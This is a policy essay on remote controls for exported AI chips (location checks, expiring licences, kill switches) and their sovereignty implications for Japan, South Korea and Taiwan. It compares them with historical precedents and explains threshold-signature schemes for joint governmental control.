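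Military computing is a more likely source of conflict. Naver Cloud has proposed a system for the Korean armed forces that would run on closed networks, from a central data centre to ships and mobile command posts (최, 2026, *"AI가 바꾼 전장"⋯네이버클라우드, '국방 소버린 AI' 해법 제시*). Small models on drones and vehicles might not need chips covered by the June 2026 text, but the central data centre probably would. On a closed network, the military might have to accept audits instead of timing checks. If its chips had expiring licences, someone would have to carry in new licences, even during a war with North Korea.

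### Taiwan

TSMC makes nearly all of the leading accelerators and does much of the advanced packaging, the step that joins a processor to its memory on a single base. It began making Blackwell processors in Arizona in October 2025 but at first had to send them to Taiwan for packaging. The American Chamber of Commerce in Taiwan's *2026 semiconductor position paper* attributes the island's lead to both manufacturing skill and a closely integrated industry. A new factory in America can't quickly reproduce that whole network of suppliers.

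Taiwan has much less influence over the design of accelerators. MediaTek and Alchip help American companies develop their own AI chips, and the start-up Neuchips designs chips that run finished models. None of them sells a general replacement for Nvidia's training chips. Foxconn and other Taiwanese companies build many of the world's AI servers, but the public computing programme still has to buy the processors from Nvidia.

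Taiwanese politicians have argued mainly about the factories. heise online's *Now official* describes a revised law that requires companies to get the economy ministry's approval for major investments abroad and lets the ministry attach conditions. The law is aimed mostly at TSMC. In December 2025 an opposition legislator, Liu Shu-pin, asked whether the government could keep TSMC's core research in Taiwan, according to TVBS News' *Legislator questions Taiwan's technology export safeguards* (2025). In March 2026 the economy minister, Kung Ming-hsin, opposed a proposed Taiwanese chip security law, separate from the similarly named American bill, because it might drive research overseas, according to a post that AI Gossip (2026) shared on an investors' site. The investment law gives Taipei some influence over where TSMC builds its factories, but none over the agreements Nvidia signs.

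Press coverage of Nvidia's monitoring requirement has mostly explained how it works. *輝達防走私新武器 10萬顆GPU可驗位置* (林, 2026), a Taiwanese report of 4 December, stresses that the software is not a satellite tracker and can't shut chips down. It adds that the system estimates location partly from communication delays, which suggests that Nvidia may already be using timing. The report is less clear about who gets the data. It says that a program sends information to a service hosted by Nvidia, but then cites TechCrunch's view that the tool doesn't itself hand data to Nvidia. A Taiwanese operator would need the contract or Nvidia's technical documents to find out.

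### A control in American hands during a Taiwan crisis

A Chinese blockade could prevent AI chips in Taiwan from receiving the licences they need to keep running, even if Washington wanted to send them. In February 2023, ships cut both undersea cables to Matsu, a group of Taiwanese islands near the Chinese coast, and residents had little internet access for about 50 days. If the main island lost its connections for that long, all chips with 30-day licences would stop working before the cables were repaired, unless their owners had saved licences or could get them by satellite.

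Electricity might run out before the licences do. Natural gas produces nearly half of Taiwan's power, and the island stores only enough for about 11 days at normal use. Demand is also growing, and AmCham Taiwan ranks energy security as the industry's top priority because AI needs so much electricity. In a long blockade, rationing would probably shut down ordinary AI data centres early. Military and emergency data centres with their own generators would keep running, and an expiring licence would do the most damage there.

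Washington might also withhold permissions deliberately. An administration that wanted to prevent escalation, or was negotiating with Beijing, could delay renewals to put pressure on Taipei. There is no evidence of such a plan, and the United States has strong reasons to help Taiwan defend itself. But an American president can already delay arms deliveries, and delaying renewals would be another way to apply pressure, one that would affect Taiwanese data centres within days.

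Some Taiwanese officials might want a remote stop command for AI chips, for use after an invasion. It could deny China thousands of working chips, much as ASML's reported ability to disable its machines could deny China a working chip factory. But Taiwan and the United States might disagree about when to use it. If Chinese troops had landed but the Taiwanese army was still fighting, American officials might want to disable chips that were close to capture while Taiwanese officers were using them to analyse drone footage. Requiring Taipei's approval would reduce this danger, but approval might be impossible to obtain once the government had lost contact with Washington.

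Location checks create fewer problems in a crisis. A landmark server in Taiwan could keep timing replies from local chips without an undersea cable, and a missed reply wouldn't stop a chip from working. Taipei would still have to protect the register of locations, because a list of the island's largest AI data centres would help China choose targets. Taiwan's objection to surveillance therefore includes the risk that someone steals the data from Washington.

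### Why dependence keeps objections quiet

Governments in the region can resist an American demand without openly rejecting it. During the 2021 chip shortage, the US Commerce Department asked semiconductor companies for information on their stocks, orders and customers. The request was voluntary, but the commerce secretary warned that she had ways to compel companies to answer. South Korean officials expressed concern about trade secrets, and TSMC promised to protect its customers' confidential information. By the November deadline, TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix had all replied but left out details about individual customers.

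That request resembled the register in the Chip Security Act, because both involve giving Washington commercial information about foreign companies. The earlier case suggests that allies would answer the new demands but try to limit the detail they provide. This would be harder with Fleet Intelligence, because the software collects the data automatically and Nvidia decides which readings to include.

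South Korea has also objected formally when American rules would clearly hurt its companies. In 2023, companies that took American subsidies for new factories could expand advanced production in China by no more than 5%, and Seoul publicly asked Washington to raise the limit to 10%. The final rule kept the 5% limit but removed a separate cap on spending. Dependence on American troops evidently doesn't prevent every public complaint, but it probably means a government needs a stronger reason to make one. A government can more easily put off objecting to a future power to disable chips than to an immediate loss at a factory.

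Taiwan's public tone tends to be milder. When the Trump administration considered tariffs on chips in April 2025, then economy minister Kuo Jyh-huei called the two countries' industries complementary and said he would seek discussions, according to Fidelity's *Taiwan to simulate impact of US tariffs on semiconductor sector*. A minister who responded so carefully to a threat to the island's most important export would be unlikely to accuse Washington of planning a kill switch.

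Companies can complain with less diplomatic risk than governments. The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include foreign chipmakers, opposed the Chip Security Act in March 2026. It warned that unproven features could undermine global trust in American chips (SIA, 2026). Asian suppliers may share that concern, but the association speaks for all its members, so its statement doesn't show what the governments in Tokyo, Seoul and Taipei think.

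Nvidia's November announcement may have given those governments another reason to ask questions privately. The company is setting up a national security team, with staff who have worked in government, to deal with the American intelligence community. The announcement doesn't connect the team with Fleet Intelligence data, but an allied intelligence agency would want a written rule on whether the team could see that data, especially if its country's defence ministry used a neocloud.

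### Reasons to welcome the controls

Japan and Taiwan have a more direct interest than most European countries in keeping AI chips away from the Chinese military, which could use them to analyse surveillance images or plan attacks on nearby forces. South Korea worries more about North Korea, but a war over Taiwan could also draw in the American troops it hosts. If location checks make smuggling more expensive, all three gain some security, even if Washington learns more about their data centres.

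Reliable checks could also protect their companies from blame. Taiwan's government watchdog, the Control Yuan (監察院), investigated the island's controls after Bloomberg reported in October 2023 that Taiwanese companies were helping Huawei build chip factories. It warned that Taiwan could face American retaliation if Washington thought the island was helping China develop its technology. In June 2025 Taipei added Huawei and SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, to its list of restricted customers. A record showing that Taiwanese-built servers had reached their proper buyers would support these controls.

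The penalty for falling under suspicion became clearer in November 2026, when Nvidia asked Dell, Super Micro and other server makers to stop shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, according to a *Financial Times* report relayed by 권 (2026) in *FT "엔비디아, 동남아 4개국 GPU 서버 출하 중단"*. Many of the affected buyers had presumably done nothing wrong. A government that could prove where its accelerators were would have a better chance of avoiding a similar halt.

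Supporters of the Act also promise faster export approvals. The July 2025 draft would let Commerce develop quicker licensing for chips with enhanced security mechanisms, but it does not guarantee any country a faster decision. NBC News' *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support* reported that companies backing the bill, which had a commercial interest in saying so, told congressional leaders that stronger verification would increase sales and open new markets.

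The benefit would be small for data centres in Japan, South Korea or Taiwan, because Washington already lets ordinary buyers there get advanced chips fairly easily. Even the withdrawn AI Diffusion Rule put all three countries in its most favoured group. Their companies have more to gain elsewhere in Asia. For example, Japan could offer to help verify the locations of its companies' chips in Malaysia if those companies could get the same exemption from the remote access rule that American companies there can already get.

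## Earlier technologies that allies used but did not control

Japan, South Korea and Taiwan depend on technology that Washington can restrict, as other allies have since the 1950s. Allied governments have relied on American missiles, satellites and fighter aircraft, and most of the world relies on the internet's domain name system, whose master key is stored at two sites in the United States. Washington shared control of some of these systems but not others.

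### Thor missiles: one key for each government

In 1957 the United States had no long-range missile ready to match those the Soviet Union was building. Its Thor missile could fly about 2,800 km, far enough to reach Moscow from England but not from America. President Eisenhower and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, discussed basing Thors in Britain when they met in Bermuda that March, and their governments signed an agreement in February 1958. The Royal Air Force eventually operated 60 Thors at 20 stations.

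American law kept the nuclear warheads in American custody. British critics feared that an American officer could start a war from British soil, and that Soviet missiles would then strike Britain. The agreement therefore made launching "a matter for joint decision by the two Governments". At each site a British officer's key started the launch, and an American officer's key armed the warhead.

Britain's veto was credible because its own crews ran the missiles and could see that the launch needed their key. They could not inspect the warhead, but an armed warhead on a missile that the RAF refused to launch was of little use to Washington. But the key did not let Britain fire against American wishes, and British bombers could not use American bombs against those wishes either. The bombs' American custodians stayed at a few bases, so the bombers could not take their weapons to other airfields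 in a crisis. Britain replaced the bombs with its own as production grew.

In May 1962 Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary, told Britain that the US would stop supporting the Thor missiles after October 1964. The missiles stood above ground and took about 15 minutes to launch, which made them vulnerable to attack, and Britain chose not to pay for them alone. The RAF retired the last ones in 1963.

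Members of Congress who toured NATO bases in 1960 found that sometimes only one American sentry guarded the nuclear bombs on allied aircraft. In 1962 President Kennedy ordered coded locks for American nuclear weapons in Europe, and the United States alone held the codes.

The comparison with accelerators fails because a dual key protects whichever side wants nothing to happen. That suited Britain because a missile is supposed to stay on the ground, but an accelerator is supposed to run all day. If its licence needed both an American and a British signature, either government could stop the chip by refusing to sign. Britain would get a veto like the one it had over Thor only if an order to shut the chip down needed both keys.

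### The Clipper chip: two agencies of one government

The White House announced the Clipper chip, the encryption device that Nvidia now cites as a warning, on 16 April 1993. Each chip contained its own secret 80-bit number, and anyone who had that number could decrypt calls made with the chip. The government split the number into two parts, each of which revealed nothing without the other. The Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology held one part, and a Treasury division held the other. Police who wanted to listen to a suspect's calls had to show legal authority, normally a court order, and obtain both parts.

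This protected users against a thief or a corrupt official at one agency. It did little to protect a bank in Frankfurt from the US government, because both agencies answered to the same president. American intelligence agencies did not need a court order to listen to foreigners' calls abroad. The Justice Department's procedures for releasing the parts stated that they created no rights for the people overheard, so the bank would have had no remedy if officials broke the rules.

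Foreign customers couldn't check the design either, because the National Security Agency kept Clipper's encryption method secret until 1998. Five outside experts, all working in the United States, reviewed it in 1993 and found no significant weakness, but a foreign government could not repeat their work. A review of the encryption also would not have shown who was getting the stored numbers.

Buyers could refuse the Clipper chip because it was voluntary and foreign companies already sold hundreds of encryption products. In 1995 Washington proposed export rules for other encryption products that would also have accepted key-holders certified by foreign governments, if those governments had suitable agreements with the United States. That would have addressed part of the foreign complaint, but Clipper had failed by 1996. Foreign mistrust was only one cause of its failure, since many Americans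 disliked it too.

A rule requiring both the Commerce Department and the Pentagon to approve the shutdown of an ally's chips would have the same weakness as Clipper. The comparison is less useful on other points. Clipper exposed the content of private conversations, whereas a location check or a licence need not reveal what a chip is computing. A buyer who distrusts Nvidia also has far fewer alternatives than a buyer of encryption had in 1993.

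### GPS and Galileo

The US military owns the Global Positioning System (GPS) and did not share control of it. From 1990 the military added a deliberate error to the civilian signal, called Selective Availability, which limited accuracy to about 100 metres. American forces and approved allied forces could remove the error with special equipment.

European aircraft, ships and telephone networks depended on the civilian GPS signal, and European governments feared that Washington might degrade it or cut it off in a crisis. They also wanted a share of the satellite industry. In May 2000 President Clinton ordered an end to Selective Availability, the deliberate degradation of the civilian signal, and accuracy improved overnight to about 20 metres or better. Europe still went ahead with its own system, Galileo, because a later president could have reversed the order. In December 2001 Paul Wolfowitz,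 a senior Pentagon official, wrote to European defence ministers with objections to Galileo. The French president, Jacques Chirac, warned that Europe would become a vassal without it. EU transport ministers approved its development in March 2002.

Washington's main technical complaint was that one of Galileo's planned signals would overlap with a new American military signal. In a war, American forces could not have jammed that Galileo signal without jamming their own. In 2004 the two sides agreed that Europe would use a different signal design and that the systems would work together. Europe got its own independent system, but accepted that Washington could deny Galileo to an enemy on a battlefield.

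Galileo began limited services in December 2016, more than 14 years after the ministers' decision, and its first full set of satellites cost about €10 billion. It has 28 usable satellites today, and most new phones can use both Galileo and GPS. That helped in July 2019, when Galileo failed for about a week and its users fell back on GPS.

In 2007, Washington announced that its next generation of GPS satellites would not have Selective Availability at all, a stronger assurance than a promise not to use it. But it is unclear how much Galileo influenced American policy, since Washington had said in 1996, before Europe committed to the project, that it intended to end the deliberate error within ten years.

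The Europeans later put an ally in a similar position. Britain had helped pay for Galileo, and a British company had built navigation equipment for many of the satellites. After Britain voted to leave the EU, it lost its planned access to Galileo's encrypted service for governments and its part in the secure work.

GPS is a poor precedent for the surveillance objection because its receivers only pick up signals and send Washington no information about their users. GPS was also easier to verify than a chip's firmware. Anyone with a receiver at a known location could measure the error in the signal, while a hidden function in an accelerator may show no sign until someone uses it. Accelerators would also be harder to replace. A phone can use both GPS and Galileo for a few pence more, but a data centre that wanted a backup for its Nvidia chips would have to buy a second set of chips and adapt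 its software to them.

### Who should hold the internet's root key?

The domain name system translates names such as europa.eu into the numerical addresses that computers use. A security extension called DNSSEC adds digital signatures that let computers check whether an address is genuine. These checks depend on a single key for the root, the list of top-level domains such as .de and .jp. Someone who stole this key could make false entries look genuine.

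Governments were arguing about who should hold the key for signing the root before anyone had created it. In November 2006 the US Department of Homeland Security circulated a draft plan for the signing to a small group of experts. Organisations in countries that had not received the draft heard about it the following March. According to SpaceWar's *Owning The Keys To The Internet*, a German news site then accused the department of demanding the internet's "master key". The Internet Governance Project, an academic group, considered the story largely a matter of perception, but noted that the department's consultants had warned of mistrust of American intentions.

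Several proposals tried to deal with that mistrust:

- In Internet Governance Project's *Securing the Root* (2007), several non-governmental organisations would each have had their own root key, and network operators would have chosen which to trust.
- VeriSign's *Root Zone Signing Proposal* (2008) would have shared control of a single key among the twelve organisations that run the root's servers, three of them based outside the United States. VeriSign, the American company that maintains the root list, offered to store the key, so it had an interest in the outcome.
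- The Commerce Department asked for public comments on sharing the key in NTIA's *Enhancing the Security and Stability of the Internet's Domain Name* (2008), and gave the example of five holders, any three of whom could sign.

The job of managing the root zone's signing key went to ICANN, the Californian non-profit organisation that coordinates the domain name system. ICANN (2010) planned to recruit 21 individuals from the internet's technical community, rather than governments or companies. The system has worked in much the same way since. Seven people hold access to the equipment at a site in Virginia, and seven others hold access at a site in California. Each signing needs at least three of the seven for the site where it takes place. The remaining seven hold shares of a recovery key that protects the backups, and rebuilding that key takes five of them. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key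 Management Policy* (2025) requires the holders to come from separate organisations with no ties to ICANN or Verisign.

The representatives come from many countries. IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* lists one American among the seven in Virginia, with others from Australia, Sweden, the Czech Republic, Zimbabwe, Chile and Sri Lanka. None of the seven in California is American. Of the seven recovery holders, two are American and one is Chinese.

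### What happens at a key ceremony

Each site holds two signing ceremonies a year. A ceremony prepares signatures for the next quarter:

1. A month or two beforehand, Verisign sends a file of the public keys that need signing, as CircleID's *Verisign's Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies* (2023) explains.
2. The key-card holders, ICANN's staff and outside auditors enter the secure room. They compare the serial numbers on sealed bags with the records of the last ceremony.
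3. Staff open the safes, and each holder unlocks a box inside that contains an access card.
4. The holders present at least three cards, one at a time, to a tamper-resistant machine that stores the signing key.
5. ICANN's staff check the file, have the machine sign it, and switch the machine off. Everything goes back into sealed bags and boxes.

ICANN streams each ceremony live, and witnesses sign a record of every step. In APNIC's *Signing the root in public* (2025), a holder writes that the reviews after each ceremony have dealt with problems as small as visible contacts on a memory card and as large as a broken safe lock that caused a two-day delay.

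The holders have less power than the quorum suggests. Their cards stay in the American buildings, and the policy sets the same published PIN, 11223344, for all of them. The machine contains the whole signing key, so the protection comes from the boxes, guards and witnesses. ICANN also has emergency procedures for when too few holders can attend, so the foreign holders need not be in the room. It sensibly used these procedures to keep the internet working during the COVID-19 pandemic, when holders sent in their box keys and watched remotely.

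APNIC's key-holder raises the more serious concern that both sites are under American jurisdiction, so the US government could stop the holders from entering. The key-holder suggests considering sites near ICANN's offices in Geneva or Singapore. The holders also have no say over which countries' domains are in the root list. They can confirm that staff signed the expected file, but not that its contents are fair.

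This would matter more with AI accelerators. German and Japanese witnesses could watch Nvidia sign a new firmware file and record its digital fingerprint, but they would still have to study the source code to know whether the firmware contained a kill switch.

Like an expiring licence, signatures made with the root key have to be renewed. Each lasts at most 21 days, and the policy normally forbids any that expire more than 180 days ahead. If the ceremonies stopped, the supply of valid signatures would run out within months, and computers that check them would begin to reject every address. But a network operator could switch off the checking or install a different root key. Operators have adopted a new one, which took over on 11 October 2026, according to IANA's *Trust Anchors and Rollovers*. The owner of an accelerator cannot switch off the checks that use Nvidia's key or replace the key.

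### Could Washington disable exported F-35s?

The F-35 is an American stealth fighter that about twenty countries have agreed to buy. In March 2025 Washington suspended military aid and intelligence for Ukraine, and European newspapers revived an old rumour that the United States could remotely disable exported F-35s. Belgium's chief of defence said he had no indication that this was possible. The Swiss defence ministry said nobody could block its aircraft from outside and it needed no one's consent to use them for its own defence.

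The Pentagon's F-35 office followed on 18 March with a denial, "There is no kill switch", which appears in *There Is No Kill Switch* on Lockheed Martin's website. Two allies had already said publicly that they were reconsidering their fighter plans (Breaking Defense, 2025). The officials who made these denials had aircraft to sell or purchases to defend, but nobody has produced evidence that a switch exists.

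Washington may not need one. In TWZ's *You Don’t Need A Kill Switch To Hobble Exported F-35s*, the American defence news site describes how the aircraft would deteriorate without support:

- **Spare parts:** the manufacturers restrict repairs, and owners must send many sealed electronic units to approved facilities. Shortages already keep American F-35s on the ground.
- **Logistics software:** an American-run network manages maintenance and loads the plan for each mission.
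- **Mission data:** files prepared in the United States help the aircraft to identify enemy radars and choose a route that avoids them. American policy bars most buyers from running their own tests of these files outside the continental United States.

An F-35 cut off from this support would still fly for a while, but it would be easier to detect and shoot down. Britain asked for its own laboratory to reprogram the mission data, but according to Bill Sweetman, an analyst quoted by TWZ, Washington refused in 2009. Only Israel has negotiated the right to operate outside the logistics network, install its own software and do its own major maintenance. The dependence is therefore partly a matter of policy, since the same aircraft can work with more local control.

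Turkey lost access to the F-35 altogether. Washington expelled it from the programme in 2019 for buying Russian missiles, a purchase that also led to the 2020 export ban, and withheld jets that Turkey had already paid for. Turkish companies had made parts for the F-35 for years, but the programme found other suppliers. This is a discouraging precedent for any ally that hopes its place in the chip supply chain will protect it from being cut off.

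Buyers have found it hard to leave the F-35 programme by choice. Two countries threatened to withdraw over problems with the aircraft, but both stayed (Insinna, 2019, *Two F-35 partners threatened to quit the program. Here's why they didn't*). Justin Bronk of RUSI, a British defence think tank, estimated that Britain would need a decade and vast investment to build a credible force without the F-35. He also argued that a country that relies on American satellites, targeting and munitions has bigger worries than the aircraft's software. That is a fair point about Taiwan or Japan in a war, when chip licences would be only one of several things they needed from Washington, but it applies less to a hospital or a university.

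A more recent case came closer to remote control. In October 2026, Ukrainian forces found that terminals for Starshield, SpaceX's military satellite service, lost their connection above about 160 km/h. Drones that chase Russian drones need to fly faster than that. *The F-35's Software Dependencies* (Marinero, 2026) reports that Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, said the US military and ultimately the President set such limits. *Ukraine Just Exposed the Weakness in Canada's F-35 Gamble* (Kauffmann, 2026) reports that President Trump denied ordering the restriction. Whoever was responsible, someone outside Ukraine could limit equipment its soldiers were using in a war, because the terminals are useless without SpaceX's satellites.

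An AI accelerator in 2026 depends less on its supplier than an F-35 or a Starshield terminal does. It can keep computing for years without new firmware, whereas an F-35 needs parts within weeks or months and a Starshield terminal needs its network constantly. An expiring licence would remove much of that independence.

### Independence, verification and exit

| Technology | Were the holders of control independent of one another? | Could a dependent state verify the arrangement? | Could it leave? |
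|---|---|---|---|
| Thor | Yes, they were two governments | Largely, because its own crews ran the missiles | Yes, by ending the deployment |
| Clipper | No, both agencies belonged to one government | No, the design was secret | Yes, by buying other encryption |
| GPS | No, there was one holder | It could measure the signal but not predict American policy | Yes, at a cost of 14 years and about €10 billion |
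| Root key | Partly, since the card-holders are independent but the staff and sites are under US law | Largely, because ceremonies are public | Yes, by changing its software settings, though leaving alone could cause confusion |
| F-35 | No, Washington decides | Only partly, because much of the software is closed | Only by replacing the aircraft, which could take a decade |

Of the earlier technologies that allies used but did not control, the F-35 is the most similar to today's AI accelerators. In both cases, a single party holds the keys, most of the code is closed, and no allied country makes a full replacement.

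Independent holders are useful only if they can physically withhold something. British officers could, because they stood beside the Thor missile with a key it needed. The root key's card-holders are just as independent, but American police could enter the building without them. A shared chip key would resemble Thor only if an ally kept its part of the key on its own territory and the chip rejected any shutdown order that lacked that part.

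The ability to switch to alternatives probably limited American power more than shared control did. Clipper's customers bought other products, and Europe, which now has Galileo, no longer has to worry much about the accuracy of GPS. Neither needed Washington to agree to share control. Switching away from American AI chips is slow, so the terms of shared control matter more in the meantime.

None of the keys protected an ally's future supplies. Britain could use its Thor key to stop a launch, but not to make Washington keep supporting the missile. Later in 1962 Washington also cancelled Skybolt, an air-launched missile that Britain planned to buy, because American forces no longer needed it. Under a 1963 agreement, Britain instead bought Polaris missiles, which it fitted with its own warheads and carried in its own submarines. It could fire them without an American key, but it still relied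 on the United States to supply and support them.

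## Keys held jointly by several governments

The Thor missile needed a key from each of two governments. A cryptographic threshold scheme can extend that idea to a larger group by dividing a key among *n* holders so that any *k* of them can use it, but fewer cannot. For example, five governments could each hold a share of the key that signs orders to AI chips and agree that any three can sign without the other two.

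Whether this would answer the sovereignty objection depends on what the signature does. The same rule that stops Washington from switching off one kind of chip would let it switch off another kind alone.

### Dividing a key into shares

The Israeli cryptographer Adi Shamir published the standard method in 1979. It relies on the fact that two points determine a straight line, three determine a parabola, and so on. A dealer chooses a random curve that crosses the vertical axis at the secret number, then gives each holder one point on the curve.

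Suppose that the secret is 6 and that any three of five holders should be able to recover it. The dealer picks two more numbers at random, say 3 and 5, and forms the parabola

*f*(*x*) = 6 + 3*x* + 5*x*<sup>2</sup>

The five holders receive the values of *f* at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, which are 14, 32, 60, 98 and 146. The secret is the value at 0, and any three holders can work it out. For the first three, the calculation is

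3 × 14 − 3 × 32 + 60 = 6

In ordinary arithmetic the size of a share gives away something about the secret. Real schemes therefore divide everything by a prime number and keep only the remainder. With 17 as the prime, the shares become 14, 15, 9, 13 and 10, and the same calculation still works:

3 × 14 − 3 × 15 + 9 = 6

Suppose the first two holders pool their shares but can't get a third. They can work out that the secret is the third share minus 3. But the third share could be any number from 0 to 16, and each possibility leads to a different secret, so the two holders know no more about the secret than before. A real key uses a prime with nearly 80 digits, which makes guessing hopeless.

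Shamir's method has two weaknesses for governments that distrust one another. The dealer knows the whole secret, and the holders must combine their shares to use it, so whoever runs the machine that combines them could keep a copy of the secret. If that machine were in Virginia, the other four governments would be relying on American honesty, much as users of the internet's root key do.

### Signing without assembling the key

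Threshold signatures avoid both problems. Each holder uses its own share to compute part of a signature, and only that part leaves the building.

In some signature schemes, the signer multiplies the secret key by a number derived from the file. Suppose that this number is 4. Someone with the whole key would compute 4 × 6 = 24, which leaves a remainder of 7. Without it, the first three holders each multiply their own share by 4 and keep the remainders, 5, 9 and 2. They then combine these numbers as before:

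3 × 5 − 3 × 9 + 2 = −10

Adding 17 gives 7, the same answer, and nobody had to see the 6. A real scheme also mixes random numbers into each part, because otherwise an eavesdropper who knew the 4 could work out a holder's share.

The result is an ordinary signature, and a chip can't detect that several parties made it. A chip with one public number in its circuits could accept instructions signed jointly by five governments without any change to its design. Petrie's security blocks, the small circuits that would check licences throughout a chip, use a type of signature for which joint signing takes more rounds of messages. Companies that store cryptocurrency for clients already sign jointly in this way.

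The holders can also create their shares without a dealer. Each chooses its own random curve and sends every other holder one point on it, and each holder's final share is the sum of the points it receives. The whole key never exists in one place. The holders can periodically replace their shares with new ones for the same key, so that an old share won't work with new ones.

Replacing shares matters for chips because nobody can change the public number fixed in a chip's circuits. If one government left the group, the others could issue new shares to a different set of holders, and every installed chip would keep working. However, the old shares would still work with one another, so three former holders who had secretly kept theirs could still sign.

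### The FlexHEG reports

The most detailed published plans for joint control are three April 2025 reports on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEGs), commissioned by ARIA, a British government research funding agency. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a tamper-proof enclosure that holds an AI chip and a second, smaller processor. This "guarantee processor" sits between the chip and the outside world. It can certify what the chip has done and block work that breaks its rules. Those rules could come from the chip's owner, a group of states, or some arrangement in between. The idea builds on the hardened security module that CNAS (2024) sketched for data-centre chips, which would block a chip that lacked current firmware or a current licence.

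Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, give short sample code for joint approval. Their version uses a separate key for each government instead of one divided key:

1. The guarantee processor stores a list of the authorised signers and their public numbers.
2. When new firmware arrives, the processor computes a digital fingerprint of the file.
3. It checks each signature against the list, ignoring strangers and anyone who has signed twice.
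4. It accepts the firmware once it has counted *k* valid signatures.

Separate keys leave a record of who signed, so a government could not approve a restriction and then deny it. A single key divided among governments normally doesn't show who signed. The chip can also require more signatures for some changes than for others. Petrie and Aarne suggest a large majority for replacing the whole system and a smaller one for adjusting a setting within agreed limits. An update could change the list of signers or the number of signatures required, so a government joining such a scheme should look most closely at the rules for making those changes.

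In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) apply this to agreements between states. In their basic arrangement, every approving government must sign a new set of rules. Each set expires after a fixed time, such as three months, and the chip stops working if its owner has not installed a newer set by then. A majority of the governments can extend the current rules, so no single government can force the chips to stop by refusing to sign the next set.

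Aarne and Petrie also consider letting any one government grant an extension. This would protect each government from the others, but a government could agree to stricter rules in public and secretly extend the old ones for some of its own data centres. If extensions instead required a majority and there were only three approvers, two of them could make demands of the third.

FlexHEGs are still at the stage of reports and plans. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, though early versions might have to compromise on security. Petrie and Aarne outline a programme costing $10–100 million that could lead to deployment in two to four years if the parts fit easily onto existing hardware. If chipmakers had to build them into new accelerators, the new chips would take an estimated 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace the old ones in advanced AI development. *Toward a Global Regime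 for Compute Governance* (2025) favours the idea but calls FlexHEGs "conceptual" and recommends pursuing simpler licensing in parallel.

A year after the three reports, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* gave joint cryptographic control of training runs its lowest grade for feasibility, "speculative", because no prototype existed. It listed basic open questions, including how to manage the keys, who would choose the signatories, and what would happen if one of them didn't respond.

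### Other plans for joint approval

Most other proposals for international control of AI give more detail on what governments should approve than on how they would hold the keys. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggests a Secure Chips Agreement among the states that produce the latest chips. It could require all parties to approve a large training run cryptographically before the chips for it start working. This power would be narrower than a general licence, since a hospital would not need anyone's signature to use a finished model.

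*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would give a coalition of states much wider authority. Any training run of more than 10<sup>22</sup> operations would need the coalition's approval, and runs above 10<sup>24</sup> would be illegal. A defence ministry's 90-day training run on 4,000 H100s would exceed the upper limit about twelve times over. An ally that joined would give up far more control of its computing than a location check requires, though it would do so by treaty and along with the other members.

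*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) sets out six layers of verification that states could stack, so that verification can survive the failure of one layer. Mechanisms on the chip are only one of the six. For an ally, the useful point is that two governments can check each other's computing without either being able to stop the other's.

Petrie's off-switch paper also recommends protecting the licensing key from thieves by requiring several independent parties to cooperate to use it. Three vaults belonging to the US Commerce Department would serve that purpose well, but they would do nothing to restrain an overbearing government.

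*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), the most recent comparison, reviews eight detailed proposals for AI agreements. It found kill switches in four and firmware-based licensing in three, but has no separate entry for keys that governments share. It examines only technical feasibility and expressly leaves friction over sovereignty aside.

### Five holders and a stop command

Suppose the United States, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and an EU body each hold one share of the key, and the chips obey a signed stop command. Suppose also that each holder independently has a 10% chance of wrongly approving any given request, perhaps because of bad intelligence, a political quarrel or an intruder in its network. The 10% is illustrative because nobody has data on how governments would behave.

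If Washington alone holds the key, the chance of a wrongful shutdown is 10%. If any three of the five must sign, it is the chance that exactly three, four or five of them are wrong at once:

10 × 0.1<sup>3</sup> × 0.9<sup>2</sup> + 5 × 0.1<sup>4</sup> × 0.9 + 0.1<sup>5</sup> ≈ 0.0086

That is about 0.9%. If all five must sign, the chance falls to 0.1<sup>5</sup>, or 0.001%.

Requiring all five holders to sign gives the most protection against a wrongful stop, but it can also block a justified one. Suppose each holder has a 10% chance of being unavailable when a request arrives, because of a damaged cable or a change of government. At least three of the five could sign 99.1% of the time, but all five could sign only 59% of the time. A three-of-five rule removes more than nine-tenths of the risk of a wrongful stop, and enough holders would almost always be available to sign.

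These figures depend heavily on the assumption that the holders judge independently, which is doubtful. Allies share intelligence, so a single false report could mislead several of them. Japan, South Korea and Taiwan also rely on the United States for their defence. If Washington could always persuade two of them to follow it, a three-of-five rule would amount to American control, and the chance of a wrongful stop would return to 10%. If two holders copied Washington only half the time and otherwise judged for themselves, the chance would still be about 4%.

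A four-of-five rule would hold up better. Washington and two loyal followers would still need one more signature, and the chance of a wrongful stop would be

0.1 × (1 − 0.9<sup>2</sup>) = 1.9%

The choice of members matters at least as much as their number. Britain and Australia see much the same intelligence as Washington, so the EU body would add more independence than they would, provided its own procedures worked. If all 27 member states had to agree before it signed, it would often be unable to sign.

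Neither Japan nor any EU country formally recognises Taiwan as a state, so the parties would need something other than an ordinary treaty to include it. The risk of Chinese forces capturing Taiwan's share is easier to manage, because that share would be useless by itself and the other four parties could replace theirs.

### Why expiring licences reverse the result

A stop command needs signatures to halt a chip, whereas an expiring licence needs them to keep it running. If *k* of *n* holders must sign each renewal, the number of refusals that will block it is

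*n* − *k* + 1

If three of five governments must sign, it takes three refusals to stop the chip, because two refusals still leave three signers. If all five must sign, one refusal is enough. (Aarne and Petrie give the number of votes needed for a veto as *n* − *k*, where *n* is the number of keyholders and *k* is the number of signatures required, but this is one too few.)

Requiring every government to sign is the safest rule for a stop command but the most dangerous one for a licence, because any one government could shut down every chip in the scheme by declining to sign. Washington would keep its kill switch, and the four allies together could not overrule it. Each ally would gain a kill switch too, but it would be little use as a deterrent if the scheme left out chips inside the United States, as the June 2026 text of the Chip Security Act does, because Brussels could then stop chips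 in Osaka but not in Texas.

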